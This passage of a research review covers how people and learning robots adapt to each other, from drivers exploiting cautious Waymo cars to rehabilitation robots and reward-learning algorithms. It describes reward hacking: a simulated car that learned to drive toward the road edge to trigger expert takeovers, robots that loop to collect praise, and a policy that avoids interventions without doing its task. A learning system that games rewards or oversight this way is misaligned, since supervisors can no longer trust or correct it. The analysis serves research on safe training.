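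People might feel no guilt about taking points from software because it has no use for them. Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this in further experiments by telling some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. The experiments do not show whether people would care about delaying a passenger in a driverless car or the drivers waiting behind it.

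The pattern also differs between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who had played one-shot Trust or Prisoner's Dilemma games in 2021, with the American participants from the earlier study. As second players in the Trust game, 56 per cent of the Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 66 per cent with a person, but the difference was not significant. The American figures were 34 and 75 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated as often with an AI as with a person.

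Japanese participants who had exploited an AI also felt guiltier about it than the Americans did, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7. The paper describes algorithm exploitation as absent in Japan, which is slightly too strong. Across both games, 61 per cent of the relevant Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 69 per cent with a person, a difference that could be real but too small for the study to detect. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, although it comes mostly from the Trust game.

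### Children in a shopping mall

A field study shows that we can infer little from online games about what happens to a robot in public. For *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) sent a remotely operated robot around a shopping complex in Osaka. When someone blocked its way, it politely asked them to move. If they didn't, it turned and went the opposite way.

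According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, groups of unsupervised children blocked a robot on purpose. Some went on to hit and kick it, and one called it an idiot eight times. The robot's politeness may have encouraged the blocking, since any child could make it turn round by standing still. The researchers did not test this by changing how the robot responded.

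Researchers taught a robot to avoid abuse by children. They used their observations to build a statistical model that estimated the risk of abuse from how long an interaction had lasted, how many pedestrians were nearby, and whether the people present were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a busier area or a taller person, so that an adult would be there to intervene. This protects the robot by changing who is around it, but doesn't change how the children behave. The children could also make a new game of chasing the robot towards their parents.

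In a companion study, researchers interviewed children who had abused the robot. Seventy-four per cent described it as human-like, 13 per cent as machine-like, and half thought that what they were doing was stressful or painful for it. Lack of empathy for a mere machine therefore does not explain the abuse very well. Making robots seem more human might reduce exploitation by adults who feel guilty about harming people, but it may not protect robots from a group of children.

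### Drivers around cautious cars

Data from road traffic cover many more people but rarely show what any one of them has learned. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied recordings made by Waymo's driverless cars on American roads. They found 706 occasions when a human driver cut in front of a Waymo car and 3,172 when one cut in front of another human driver nearby.

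The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. The difference remained when the researchers compared only cases with similar speeds. But drivers left gaps of less than 5 metres in 9.1 per cent of cases with Waymo cars, compared with 14.4 per cent with human drivers. If people were simply taking as much advantage of the driverless cars as they could, these very small gaps would probably be more common with Waymo cars.

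Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will yield, or they may have correctly judged that a car which brakes smoothly and reliably needs less room. Drivers who cut in were typically about 7 kilometres an hour faster than the Waymo car, compared with about 4 when they cut in front of a human, and the researchers take this as a sign of exploitation. But a faster car pulls away from the one behind it, which makes a short gap less dangerous.

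Each recording lasted only nine seconds and did not identify the drivers, so nobody can tell whether those who cut in closest had met Waymo cars before. Experiments offer some evidence that people respond to how the car drives. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which people's driving differed significantly depending on whether an autonomous car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes an earlier field test in which 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones.

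Some drivers knowingly exploit the cars. In *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, a woman in Austin, Texas, told InsideEVs that she goes first at stop signs even when it is the Waymo car's turn, because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop." This is only an anecdote, but it is direct evidence of motive, which recordings of gaps and speeds cannot provide.

What a driver has learned about a self-driving car may not stay true. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported that Waymo's cars, which used to be exceptionally deferential, were driving more assertively by late 2025. A driver who counts on the old behaviour could pull out in front of a car that no longer waits. People who rarely meet the cars may take longest to notice the change. A software update can reach a whole fleet long before all the drivers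 around it have adjusted.

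## How human feedback and corrections teach unintended habits

People deliberately teach robots by praising or criticising what they do, demonstrating tasks, or taking over the controls when something goes wrong. But a robot learns from the signals people actually give, and these can reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

### Praise that makes finishing a bad choice

In an invented example, a person teaches a robot to reach its charging dock, using one key for praise and another for criticism. The robot is one step from the dock. If it docks, it earns +1 and the task ends. If it steps away, the person gives it −0.5, then +1 when it returns to where it was. Each trip away and back earns a net 0.5, and the robot can repeat it forever.

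Docking straight away is worth 1. The value of the endless loop depends on the discount factor γ:

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Value of docking now | Value of the endless loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |

Once the discount factor γ is above about 0.82, the loop is worth more than docking, so a robot that maximises its reward will keep stepping away from the dock and back instead of docking. With γ = 0.99, the person would have to praise docking about 25 times as much as a step back to prevent this. It would be easier to criticise a step away as strongly as they praise a step back. The loop would then be worth −1/(1 + γ), which is negative for any γ.

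Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem. They argue that it is likely because people tend to praise more than they criticise. Of 46 people who had taught simulated agents to play Tetris or drive a car up a hill, 45 gave more praise than criticism in total, including eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game.

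Knox and Stone took recorded feedback from 19 of the people who had trained the car. They built a model of each person's feedback that predicted how much praise an action would get, and had an agent learn from those predictions. With γ = 1, all 19 agents got the worst possible score because they never reached the top of the hill within the time limit. With γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 got that score. Some drove well at first and then got worse as they learned. All 19 collected more predicted praise with γ = 1 than with γ = 0, which counts only the immediate reward. The researchers watched five of the agents with γ = 1, and each kept repeating a loop of movements.

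In the first experiment, nobody could change the feedback when the cars started circling. In a second, 42 people each trained a simulated robot live, in a small maze where the goal was at least 19 steps away. Robots with a discount factor (γ) of 0, which considered only immediate reward, were significantly more likely to reach the goal all five times than those with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. Some trainers tried to adapt. One, whose robot had γ = 0.9, found that it barely responded to praise and began to rely on punishment. But 35 of the 42 trainers still gave feedback containing at least one positive circuit, a loop of actions that earns the robot net positive reward each time it repeats them.

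The simplest remedy is a low discount factor, which worked best in both experiments. However, a robot that counts only immediate praise needs the person to show it what to do at each step. If something blocks its usual route, it cannot use its knowledge of the goal to find another.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that they could often keep a longer horizon by letting the task continue after the robot reached the goal. In the invented example, suppose the robot starts again one step from the dock each time it docks. Docking every time is then worth 1/(1 − γ), or 20 with γ = 0.95, compared with 4.6 for dithering. In several user studies, people trained far-sighted agents this way. Excess praise still caused trouble when agents mainly updated their estimates for situations close to their current one. A robot in a complicated environment may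 have to learn this way because it cannot keep recalculating the value of every possible situation.

### Praise that fades as the robot improves

People also adjust their feedback to what they expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and the dog behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. People rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, with labels that included treats and a mild electric shock.

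| How the dog had behaved before | Average rating of the same first step in round 3 |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The dog followed a script and learned nothing, so the difference in feedback came from what people had seen it do earlier. People who had seen it behave badly tended to reward the step as an improvement, and the others tended to punish it.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

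A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of action a in situation s is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking that action and V(s) is the total expected if the learner acts as it usually does. Suppose there are three ways to carry a cup, worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle way has an advantage of about +5 when the robot almost always uses the worst way, but about −5 once it almost always uses the best. By then the best way has an advantage of about 0, because it is what the robot usually does. A trainer whose feedback matches the advantage will therefore praise a good habit less as the robot acquires it.

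The results for the dog fit this only partly. A dog that had been "alright" and did the same again should have received a rating of about 0, but it got the harshest ratings of all. Perhaps people were annoyed that two rounds of feedback had changed nothing.

Fading praise is a problem for a robot that treats praise as a fixed measure of an action's worth. Knox and Stone's TAMER system, for example, learns to predict the feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose that after a lot of enthusiastic praise it predicts 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward, and the person then gives a single +1 for staying still. If the robot corrects its prediction by half the error, its prediction for staying still falls to 2.5, so it abandons the action the person just praised and moves forward.

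MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect consistently with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They trained it with many rapid rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, and separately to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one small reward for this, it started moving forward.

Their alternative is an algorithm called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), which changes the policy directly:

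Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, f is the person's feedback, and α is the learning rate. Changing θ in the direction given by the last term makes action a more likely. Even mild praise therefore makes the action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely. Without feedback, θ doesn't change, so the robot can keep a habit after the trainer stops praising it.

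The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several parts, such as going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer was a co-author of the paper and knew how the algorithm worked, so the results do not show how well an ordinary user would do.

COACH also depends on assumptions about how quickly people respond. The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, while people take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so their feedback arrives 6 to 24 actions late. MacGlashan and colleagues set the delay to six actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found that a delay of just over a second worked for a different task and different trainers. With the wrong setting, praise for a good turn could strengthen whatever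 the robot did just before or after it.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can settle on a suboptimal policy even when feedback follows the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges for this and two other styles of feedback. The proof covers only trainers who follow one of those styles, and a tired or impatient trainer may not.

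### Habits copied from demonstrations

People can teach a robot by demonstrating a task instead of scoring its behaviour, but the robot may copy more than they intended. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 164 hours of demonstrations in which one person controlled a pair of physical robot arms while another worked alongside them. Both people knew the order of the steps, so the robot's operator could start reaching for an object before the other person had pointed to it. A robot cannot learn when to act from a cue that came too late or never came, so the researchers told each person to act only after seeing what the other did.

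The researchers also set two rules to produce the behaviour they wanted. Whenever a collision was imminent, the operator pulled the robot's arms back decisively, so that it would learn to yield by default. In tasks where the other person directed the robot by pointing, that person waited between 0 and 30 seconds before pointing, so that the robot would learn to wait for the gesture instead of acting on the written instruction alone.

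In tests on six tasks, robots trained on the resulting data had fewer collisions and made fewer mistakes about gestures than robots trained on demonstrations with nobody else present. This comparison shows that having a person in the data helps, but it does not isolate the effect of either rule. Song and colleagues had told the operators to yield, so the demonstrations specified the robots' yielding even though nobody programmed it. They nonetheless describe the behaviour as emerging from the data.

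### Provoking takeovers and avoiding them

Demonstrations recorded in advance cannot cover every mistake a robot will make. Many developers therefore let the robot work while someone watches, takes over when necessary, and hands control back. The corrections become training data for the next version.

A robot's software needs a rule for interpreting human takeovers, and different rules can teach opposite habits. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) describes a simulated car that learned from a human expert's takeovers. When the researchers removed the penalty for needing a takeover, the car learned to trigger takeovers by driving straight towards the edge of the road, and it repeatedly left the road when tested alone. The software assigned high values to the expert's actions, and those values spread back to the car's actions that led to a takeover.

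This is a clear, documented case of emergent behaviour. Heading for the edge worked only because the expert reliably prevented the crash. The remedy is to penalise the car for each takeover, and *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later simulated-driving system, includes such a penalty in its learning objective.

A robot that learns only to avoid takeovers can fail to learn its task. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes how an algorithm called RLIF gives the robot a negative reward each time a person starts to take over. The robot does not have to copy the person's correction, so the correction need not be a good one. But *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives an example in which RLIF learned to avoid takeovers without completing the task. This can happen because a supervisor may have no reason to step in even when the robot's behaviour achieves nothing.

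The paper's own method, RIFT, combines the takeovers with the robot's earlier policy. Among the behaviours that avoid takeovers, it favours those close to that policy. With RIFT, the robot completed the task in the same example, and the method improved policies across a broad range of ways of intervening. It presumably needs a reasonably good earlier policy.

### How reliable the corrections are

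*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The robot loses one point for every time step until it succeeds, and many more if it fails. A second network predicts how many steps remain. The software labels an action positive if it reduces that number by enough, and negative otherwise. The model trains on both kinds of action, then produces the positive kind when the robot is working.

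Human corrections are an exception, because the software always labels them positive. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method for humanoid robots in shops, uses the same rule.

There is some evidence that human corrections are not always better than the robot actions they replace. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote robot control supervised simulated robots as they learned three tasks, and tended to take over when progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, so labelling every correction positive would have reinforced many actions that were no improvement. The researchers recommend using corrections as soft guidance. However, they compared individual actions, and a clumsy first movement may still be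 part of a good recovery. Physical Intelligence also used expert operators, who may make better corrections.

The timing of takeovers is unreliable too. In *GAINS* (2026), two operators watched the same videos of robot failures several times and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed by over ten frames, or a third of a second, between viewings. If the software treats everything before a takeover as acceptable, a late takeover leaves part of the robot's mistake in the data as an example of good behaviour.

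Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with delayed corrections. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a person who steps in only after the robot's recent errors have added up to a threshold, and takes the delay into account during training. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) instead tries to prevent the delay by showing the operator a preview of the robot's planned movement in the actual workspace, so the operator can take over before the robot carries it out. The software compares the rejected plan with what the operator did from the same position, so it does not have to estimate when the mistake began.

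When a person takes control of a robot to correct it, the switch can disturb the robot. *ROVE* (2026) cites experiments in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made a robot hand jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards. A robot that learns to copy the whole correction might also learn the jump.

### Learning from results

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that takeovers are disruptive and that even experts cannot guarantee consistency in them. They rely on corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and on the robot's own successes and failures to improve finer details such as speed. In one test, they laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led a physical robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot folded the shirt properly 97 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that learning from results can remove a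 bad habit, provided someone has noticed the habit and counts it as failure.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, compared learning from results with imitation on 16 physical robots. Each method had four hours to improve a shared policy, which gave it about 60 hours of experience across the fleet. The imitation method, HG-DAgger, learned from successful runs that could include human corrections. The researchers' own method, LWD, also learned from failures and used each run's final outcome to judge the actions in it. These are the scores for the four longest tasks, where 1 is perfect:

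| Task | Before deployment | HG-DAgger | LWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewing tea | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Making fruit juice | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Making a cocktail | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Packing shoes | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Imitation helped a lot with the shoes but not at all with the juice, and the score for tea fell slightly. Wang and colleagues think inconsistent corrections are a likely reason. But LWD also learned from more data, including the failed runs, so the comparison does not show how much harm the corrections did.

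*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses no corrective actions after the initial training. People working with its fleet of 96 robots only label outcomes and reset the workspace. This removes the habits that come from copying corrections, but the robots still depend on people to judge success consistently.

If people still step in, judging a robot by results creates a new risk that its mistakes will count as part of a success. In LWD, a run that a person rescues gets the same success label as one that the robot completes alone. Wang and colleagues found that crediting actions with results many steps later worked less well during deployment. They suggest this may be because those results depend on both the robot's actions and the person's.

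A physical robot could therefore learn that a mistake is harmless because someone always corrects it, as the simulated car did with the edge of the road. This is only a prediction, since Wang and colleagues do not report it and LWD did well in their tests. The obvious precaution would be to label rescued runs separately from those the robot completed alone.

### When operators work around the robot

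The operators also change. *MILE* (2025) models people as taking over when they predict the robot will fail, so their corrections depend on what they think of the robot. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes experts intervening less often as an agent becomes more proficient.

Operators may take over less often because the robot has improved or because they have changed their own behaviour. *I3L* (2026) describes three operators with different levels of experience who taught a physical arm to hang up mugs, in three rounds of 25 attempts. The total share of the work that each operator did by taking over fell from 16.1 to 11.8 per cent, from 34.6 to 19.9 per cent and from 16.4 to 14.7 per cent. The paper attributes this to better policies, which is plausible, but the share would also fall if the operators learned to tolerate small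 errors or to set up the mugs in a way that suited the robot.

Suppose a kitchen robot puts away 100 cups a day, half glass and half plastic. It drops one glass cup in five and one plastic cup in fifty, so it succeeds with 89 per cent of the cups. Its operator notices and starts putting away nine out of ten glass cups by hand. The robot now handles 5 glass cups and 50 plastic ones and drops one of each, so its success rate rises to 96 per cent although it has learned nothing. The data for the robot's next version then contain only a tenth as many attempts with glass, where it most needs practice.

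None of these studies followed operators and successive versions of a robot for long enough to show whether this happens. It would also be easy to miss, because there is a record of each takeover but not of the cups that the operator never gives to the robot. Developers could check by testing each version on a fixed set of tasks that the operators do not choose. In the example, a test with equal numbers of glass and plastic cups would still give 89 per cent.

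Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence start each new round of training from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest version, which they found useful for avoiding drift. This should stop small distortions from building up in the model's weights. It would not help with the glass cups, because the new version would still learn from data in which the cups hardly appear.

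## What happens when person and robot correct the same error

An exoskeleton and its wearer, or a rehabilitation robot and a patient, act on the same limb at the same time, whereas only one is in control at a time when an operator takes over from a robot. When both act at once, the person and the robot each respond to the remaining error, which already includes the effect of the other's last response.

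### Two corrections at once

Suppose a person and a robot push a trolley down a corridor and both try to keep it in the middle. Let e be its distance from the middle. At each step, the person's push would remove a fraction a of that distance, and the robot's push would remove a fraction b. They push together, so the new distance is

e′ = e − ae − be = (1 − a − b) e

The error shrinks as long as the factor 1 − a − b lies between −1 and 1, which means that a + b must be between 0 and 2. A negative factor means the trolley crosses the middle at every step. This is what happens when it starts 10 centimetres to one side:

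| | Factor | Error after steps 1 to 4 (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| One partner, removing 0.9 | 0.1 | 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 |
| Both, removing 0.9 each | −0.8 | −8, 6.4, −5.1, 4.1 |
| One partner, removing 1.1 | −0.1 | −1, 0.1, −0.01, 0.001 |
| Both, removing 1.1 each | −1.2 | −12, 14.4, −17.3, 20.7 |

In the last row, two partners who would each do well alone drive the trolley into the wall. The trolley swings more and more widely, although neither partner's rule specifies this, and the swinging stops as soon as one of them lets go.

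The problem arises because the partners correct the error simultaneously. If they took turns, each pair of turns would multiply the error by (1 − a)(1 − b), or 0.01 when a and b are both 1.1. Alternatively, the robot could predict the person's correction and supply only the remainder, so that b = 1 − a. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, Hafs, Farr and colleagues present a controller along these lines, which predicts how the user will act during a movement.

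Slow reactions make the problem worse. If both partners respond to the error as it was one step earlier, a + b has to stay below 1 instead of 2. If each corrected 0.6 of that earlier error, the error would grow over time, although it would die out if only one of them were correcting.

A robot that corrects very gently avoids this but may hardly help. In *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*, Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues (2017) simulated a human and a machine that both learn to reduce a shared error. With some settings, the two stalled or got out of sync. They converged quickly when the machine learned at a moderate rate, largely regardless of how the human learned. People who steered a distorted cursor with an adaptive machine also performed best at moderate learning rates and rated those rates highest.

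*Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system* reports a similar trade-off for myoelectric control, in which a device reads electrical signals from a person's muscles. Small corrections by the machine made adaptation slow and incomplete, while larger ones sped it up but amplified noise. Varying the size of the corrections combined the advantages of both.

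### How the person's share can fade away

Once the error is small, it no longer reveals who is doing the work. Suppose lifting an arm takes 10 units of force. The person supplies h and the robot r, and both increase their force when the arm falls short:

e = 10 − h − r

h′ = (1 − f) h + ae

r′ = (1 − g) r + be

The new terms, f and g, are the fractions of their force that the person and the robot, respectively, drop at each attempt unless an error pushes it back up. People seem to reduce their effort this way. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes a model in which the nervous system adapts by balancing error against effort.

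When the forces stop changing, what each partner drops must equal what the error adds, so fh = ae and gr = be. If the robot never drops any force, g is 0 and the error must be 0 too. But then nothing replaces the force that the person drops, so h falls to 0 and the robot does all the lifting. If the robot also eases off, dividing one equation by the other gives

h/r = ag / (bf)

The table shows both cases, starting from no force on either side, with a = b = 0.2 and f = 0.05.

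| Attempts | Robot keeps its force (g = 0): person, robot, error | Robot eases off (g = 0.1): person, robot, error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9, 5.5, 0.6 | 4.9, 3.6, 1.5 |
| 50 | 1.5, 8.3, 0.2 | 5.7, 2.9, 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.5, 9.5, 0.1 | 5.7, 2.9, 1.4 |

With the robot that keeps its force, accuracy improves while the person stops trying. A therapist who watched only the arm's position would see the best results when the patient was doing almost nothing. With the robot that reduces its force, the person does two-thirds of the work, but the arm never quite reaches the right height.

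Rehabilitation researchers call the person's declining effort "slacking". *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* defines it as a slow, automatic reduction in effort when movement error is small, so the term does not imply that the patient is lazy or has decided to stop trying.

### Rehabilitation robots that ease off

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, tested a robot of this kind on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill. A light robot attached to the lower leg created an artificial impairment by pushing the leg upwards during each swing, with a peak force of about 6 per cent of body weight. At first people stepped too high. Over tens of steps they learned to push back, and when the researchers unexpectedly removed the push, they stepped too low. This after-effect measures how much of the correction the person had learned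 to make.

The same robot could also help by cancelling part of its own push. Emken and colleagues derived the rule for this help by minimising a weighted sum of the person's error and the robot's force. From earlier measurements, they estimated that people keep about 76 per cent of their corrective force from one step to the next when there is no error. With the researchers' settings, the robot keeps only 40 per cent, so it eases off faster than the person does.

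They tried three versions:

- **Basic version.** The robot's help greatly reduced people's errors at the start and then declined, but it never reached zero, partly because the robot kept responding to the natural variation in people's steps.
- **Version that ignored ordinary variation.** The help faded to zero for all ten people, apart from brief returns when someone made an unusually large error. Their after-effects were about as large as when they had learned without help.
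- **Version that eased off too slowly.** Four of the ten people walked with a robot that kept 90 per cent of its force. It ended up cancelling 62, 88, 99 and 117 per cent of the impairment, and the after-effects were significantly smaller than after unassisted practice.

The third result fits the prediction that a robot will take over if it reduces its help more slowly than the person reduces their effort. But the simple model cannot explain the 117 per cent, because in that model the robot's share never settles above 100 per cent. The real robot's rule also included a term for the known strength of the impairment, which added some help at every step even without an error. A robot that eases off slowly accumulates more of this help, so people reducing their effort may not account for all of the takeover.

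Emken and colleagues point out that this was not rehabilitation. Healthy people adapted to a push within minutes, whereas patients recover over months and may have weakness or spasticity that the model leaves out. The gentler introduction can also slow learning, so they suggest keeping it for tasks where large errors would be dangerous or discouraging.

*Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes a robot that learned how much force each stroke patient needed to complete a reaching movement. The patients let it do most of the work of lifting their arm. When the researchers made the robot reduce its force whenever the error was small, the patients put in more effort and their errors rose only slightly.

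How much slacking harms recovery is less certain. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more recovered less movement. But people with more severe injuries might both rely on the robot more and recover less for other reasons. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* identifies only two clinical trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a robot for walking practice, with no specific measure against slacking. The other used a robot that moved people's wrists while they stayed passive.

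Slacking is not inevitable either. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, a robot gave two patients more help if their movements became less smooth. The help did not increase over five trials, which suggests that the patients kept working. This is weak evidence, because there were only two patients and five trials, and in the simple model the person's share takes dozens of attempts to fade.

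### Sharing a cursor with a fast or slow learner

The formula for h/r predicts that the same person will correct more or less of the error depending on how their partner learns and forgets. *Reach contributions during visuomotor adaptation are differentially influenced by one's virtual partner* (Al Afif, 2024) comes close to testing this. A hundred people each used a handle to move a cursor towards a target. After 50 normal trials, the cursor's path was off by an angle for 200 trials, so people had to aim to one side to compensate. Half knowingly shared control of the cursor with a program, and the other half worked alone.

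The two programs came from a model that explains a single person's adaptation as the sum of two processes, one that learns and forgets quickly and one that does both slowly. In the values Al Afif uses to illustrate the model, the fast process corrects 22.7 per cent of the error on each trial and forgets 40.3 per cent of what it has learned, while the slow process corrects 4.9 per cent and forgets 0.2 per cent. With these values, g/b is about 1.8 for the fast partner and 0.04 for the slow one, so in the long run people should make far more of the correction themselves with the fast partner.

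People with the fast partner did less of the correcting early on but most of it later. People with the slow partner did more at first, and then their contribution drifted down. They ended up performing much like others who had faced half the angle alone, so they gave up a good part of the work but not all. The experiment lasted a single session, and the partner was a program that affected only the cursor. But the two groups had the same task and instructions, so the experiment is good evidence that how a partner learns can determine how much a person does.

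### Which outcome an adaptive machine can reach

In the examples so far, both partners want the same thing. When their aims differ, the way the machine adapts can also decide whose aims prevail. Here is an invented example. A person chooses a number h, and a machine moves its own number m towards h. The person's cost, which they want to keep low, is

(h − 6)² + m²

If the machine adjusts m very slowly, the person sees no immediate effect of h on m and chooses h = 6. The machine eventually reaches 6 as well, and the cost is 36. If the machine adjusts m at once, the person soon notices that a high h brings a high m. The person's best choice is then h = 3, and the cost is 18. The machine has the same aim in both cases and differs only in speed.

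The first outcome is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, as with a convention. The second is a Stackelberg equilibrium, as in the leader-follower model of driving, but here the person leads.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested such predictions in three experiments with 20 people each. The machine was an algorithm, not a robot. People moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their own action and on the machine's, which they could not see. The machine was minimising a different quantity.

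In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, people's choices were close to the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, they were close to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, which gave people a better outcome. Chasnov and colleagues note that speed would have made no difference if people had also adjusted their actions by gradient descent on their own cost. People must therefore have taken some account of how the machine would respond.

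In the second, the machine compared pairs of trials to estimate how each person responded to it, then chose its best rule for responding to that person. People adapted in turn, and over repeated rounds the two moved towards an equilibrium in which each side's assumption about the other is correct. The shift was significant in the rules people followed but not in their actions, and it again favoured the person.

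The third machine tried two slightly different rules and moved toward whichever one lowered its own cost. It did not need information about the person's cost. In the invented example, if the machine sets m = Lh, the person's best choice is h = 6/(1 + L²), which is 3 when L = 1 and 1.2 when L = 2. By changing L, the machine can move the person to almost any number between 0 and 6, even though the person chooses optimally every time. In the experiment, the machine's final cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible, and people's costs rose.

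The experiment gave people one clear goal, one number to control and no way to quit. Outside the laboratory, people might notice that they were losing and refuse to cooperate, as some drivers did with cars that cut in. The same method could be useful for a rehabilitation robot. The quantity it minimises could include the patient's lack of effort, so that the robot would search for a way of helping that kept the patient working.

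### Telling who has adapted

Burden and other researchers at the University of Washington have applied game theory to interfaces in which a person learns together with a decoder, the software that turns muscle or brain signals into movement. In a 2026 experiment by Madduri and colleagues using muscle signals, the decoder's learning rate and other settings affected performance and how users appeared to behave.

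In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) argues that such data cannot generally reveal how the users themselves adapted. Researchers estimated each user's behaviour by fitting a straight line relating the situation on the screen to the user's muscle activity. But changing the decoder also changes which situations arise.

For example, suppose someone pushes as hard as the error is large, up to a limit of 5. While errors stay below 5, the fitted line has a slope of 1. If a change in the decoder makes the errors about 10, the slope falls to 0.5, and the person seems half as responsive even though their behaviour hasn't changed. Waggoner's formal proof covers the opposite case, in which the person's behaviour varies but the fitted line stays the same. Both cases weaken claims about the person but not the results about the pair. Waggoner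 suggests adding random changes to the decoder, independent of the person's actions, to separate the two.

*Myoelectric co-adaptation* raises a more basic doubt about linear models. It proposes that control by muscle signals works only intermittently because the person and machine form a chaotic system, which a slight change can switch between stable and unstable behaviour. The researchers designed a ten-day experiment to explore this.

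### Switching between predictions

A robot that predicts what a person intends can overcorrect its prediction instead of its position. Suppose a robot helps by fetching whichever of two cups it predicts the person wants. The person reaches for the left cup, and the robot does too. The person then leaves that cup to the robot and reaches for the right one. The robot predicts that they want the right cup and changes direction, so the person turns back to the left.

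This problem is well understood mathematically for machines. *Decentralized Goal Assignment and Safe Trajectory Generation in Multi-Robot Networks* (2014) explains that a system with several modes can switch endlessly between them, or "chatter", at a boundary where the modes push against each other. The remedy is hysteresis, a built-in resistance to switching back. In the paper's system, once two robots have agreed who goes where, they do not revisit the agreement until they have lost contact and met again.

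The cup-fetching robot could do something similar by changing cups only when it was at least 80 per cent sure that the person wanted the other one. Small fluctuations around 50 per cent would then have no effect, but the robot would also be slower to respond when the person did change their mind.

Direct evidence of such switching with people is scarce. The clearest case so far is the table-carrying pilot, in which a robot with a one-step memory and its partner kept giving way to each other. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (2020) offers a weaker hint. The researchers expected a robot that inferred the person's plan to need fewer safety stops than simpler robots, but it needed the most. They suggest that people could easily adapt to the simpler robots because their behaviour was fairly fixed. For example, people could learn to wait for a robot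 that always went first. The study was too small for significance tests, and a safety stop can have many causes besides switching.

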